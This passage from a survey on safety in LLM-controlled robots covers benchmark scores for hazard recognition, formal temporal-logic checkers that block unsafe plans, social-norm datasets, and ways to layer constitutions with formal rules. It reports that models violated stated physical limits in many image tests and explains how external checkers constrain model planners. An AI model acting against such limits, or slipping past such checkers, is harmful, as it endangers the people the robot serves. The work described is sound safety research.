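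GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. They were worse at predicting whether an action would reduce or increase the danger, with a best score of 74%. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40 points lower on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. The models violated the stated physical limits in 38.6% to 75% of the image tests.

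Newer models have overtaken the last of these results. Hansen and Xu report large gains for Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planning model in the July 2026 release, in following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a software company's blog post, gives these figures from Google's comparison:

| Model | Follows safety instructions | Detects people within a metre |
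|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

ER 1.6 was only a few months old, but it did worse than general models not built for robots. A team therefore has to repeat its safety tests whenever it changes the model, even if the written rules stay the same.

Google also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests how the planner decides to use its tools. According to Parada, it checks whether the planner refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. This is closer to a robot's work than labelling instructions, but it still covers only selected cases. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, points out that resetting a simulation after a failure does not show that a robot could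 recover physically. A physical failure can also have effects that cannot be undone, such as a user's fall.

### A separate checker with formal rules

Instead of relying on the model's judgement, engineers can test its plans against formulas. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, the paper that introduced RoboGuard (2025), combines a trusted language model with a component that holds the robot's plan to safety rules in LTL. *T3 Planner* (2025) uses signal temporal logic (STL), which applies the operators of LTL to measured quantities such as distance and time. It checks a plan in three stages:

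1. One module proposes a sequence of places to visit. The checker looks for obstacles, wrong locations and visits in the wrong order.
2. A second module assigns a time to each place. If the timing breaks the formula, it has to try again.
3. A third module writes the code that moves the robot. If the resulting path breaks the formula, it has to write new code.

STL also measures how narrowly a path passes or fails. Suppose the robot's gripper must always stay at least 10 cm from the user's face. If d(t) is the distance in centimetres at time t, the margin is

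ρ = the smallest value of d(t) − 10 along the path

A path that comes within 14 cm has a margin of 4 and passes, but one that comes within 7 cm has a margin of −3, so the planner must produce another path.

*SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for evaluating robots run by large models, notes that software can often check whether a plan's steps are in the right order without simulating physics. For example, software can reject a plan to undress the user before closing the curtains. But predicting whether a hot cup will burn someone requires a physical simulation or a real trial.

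SENTINEL tests a sample of possible runs, which its developers state gives no formal guarantee. If 300 independent runs contain no violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence). For a robot that dresses someone twice a day, a 1% rate would mean about seven violations a year. *LogicGuard* (2025), which adds a temporal-logic critic to a language-model planner, likewise reports tests only in simulated environments, including the game Minecraft.

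A checker can block forbidden actions while the robot is in use. If every command has to pass through it, engineers can prove that no command breaks the curtains rule, whatever the language model proposes, as long as the sensor readings are right. But blocking cannot make a robot act. If the planner never proposes calling for help after a fall, the checker must be able to issue the call itself, as De Sanctis and colleagues' enforcer can.

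*Graphormer-Guided Task Planning* (2025) criticises LTL-based methods for requiring engineers to list every safety condition in advance. If a language model mistranslates one of these conditions into logic, the checker will block the wrong actions every time.

### Courtesy, compassion and culture

The tests described so far mostly concern injury and crime. Hospital reports are a good source of burns and falls, but they would not record that a robot had exposed someone to the neighbours. Other researchers have built datasets about social norms. *EgoNormia* (2025) has 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos of people interacting, covering safety, privacy, personal distance, politeness, cooperation, coordination and communication. The best model tested scored 54%, compared with 92% for people. The models tested are nearly two years old, so the gap has probably narrowed.

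*Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) tests whether language models can use social norms to work out which object a speaker means. For example, someone who asks for "the cup" probably doesn't want the one another person is drinking from. The dataset's 9,000 items are variations on only 51 scenarios. Models struggled to answer consistently unless the prompt stated the relevant norm, which is a good reason to write norms down even though the training data presumably included them. *NormAct* (2026) tests whether embodied agents follow unspoken norms without being told to.

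Together, the tests cover the five SLEEC categories unevenly:

| Category | What the tests include |
|---|---|
| Social | Politeness, privacy and personal distance in EgoNormia |
| Legal | Theft, blackmail and discrimination in Azeem and colleagues' study |
| Ethical | Injuries and dilemmas in ASIMOV |
| Empathetic | Little beyond the robot's facial expressions in Azeem and colleagues' study |
| Cultural | Mainly whether a robot treats people worse because of their religion or nationality |

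The facial expressions show why compassion is hard to score. GPT-3.5 chose pity on seeing a blind person. Azeem and colleagues cite research in which disabled people describe pity as harmful, though a designer might take it for kindness. Respecting someone's culture also takes more than avoiding discrimination. A dressing robot that treated everyone identically would pass a discrimination test but still never offer help with religious vestments.

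The way researchers collect judgements makes cultural differences harder to see. Jindal and colleagues had five people rate each injury scenario and video, and dropped items on which the raters disagreed too much. This makes sense for judging whether a pan is hot enough to burn a child, but raters from different backgrounds might well disagree about who counts as undressed, and the benchmark would then lose that item. Sermanet and colleagues don't recommend one constitution for every robot, because they accept that rules need adapting to local laws and cultures.

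### Dividing the work between the two kinds of rule

Constitutions and formal rules fail in different ways, which is the best argument for using both. *EvoPlan* (2026) proposes using a constitution to help judge whether a task is appropriate, and then STL formulas to constrain how the robot carries it out. The dressing robot's constitution could deal with requests nobody foresaw, such as one to film a visitor in secret. A formal rule could cover keeping the curtains closed during dressing, because the trigger and response are clear and a mistake would matter.

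Google's robots already combine learned judgement with conventional safeguards. The *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) report describes several layers, including reasoning about everyday hazards, speaking respectfully and avoiding collisions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover. This works only if the layers have different weaknesses. If the constitution and the formal checker both rely on the same camera model to tell whether the user is dressed, a single misreading will make both fail.

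The two sets of rules can also contradict each other. A constitution might tell the robot to respect the user's wishes, while a formal rule makes it refuse the user's request to open the curtains. Tools such as LEGOS-SLEEC cannot detect such conflicts until somebody translates the constitution into events and measures. The team should at least decide which set of rules takes priority.

Even a robot that passes all these tests may not be fit for a particular home. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, argues that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but insufficient, because it tests a model without certifying the whole robot or determining what that robot may do at a given site. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, such as healthcare. A team that wanted to use the model in a robot like ALMI, which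 has to call for help after a fall, would have to give that duty to a separate system or choose another model.
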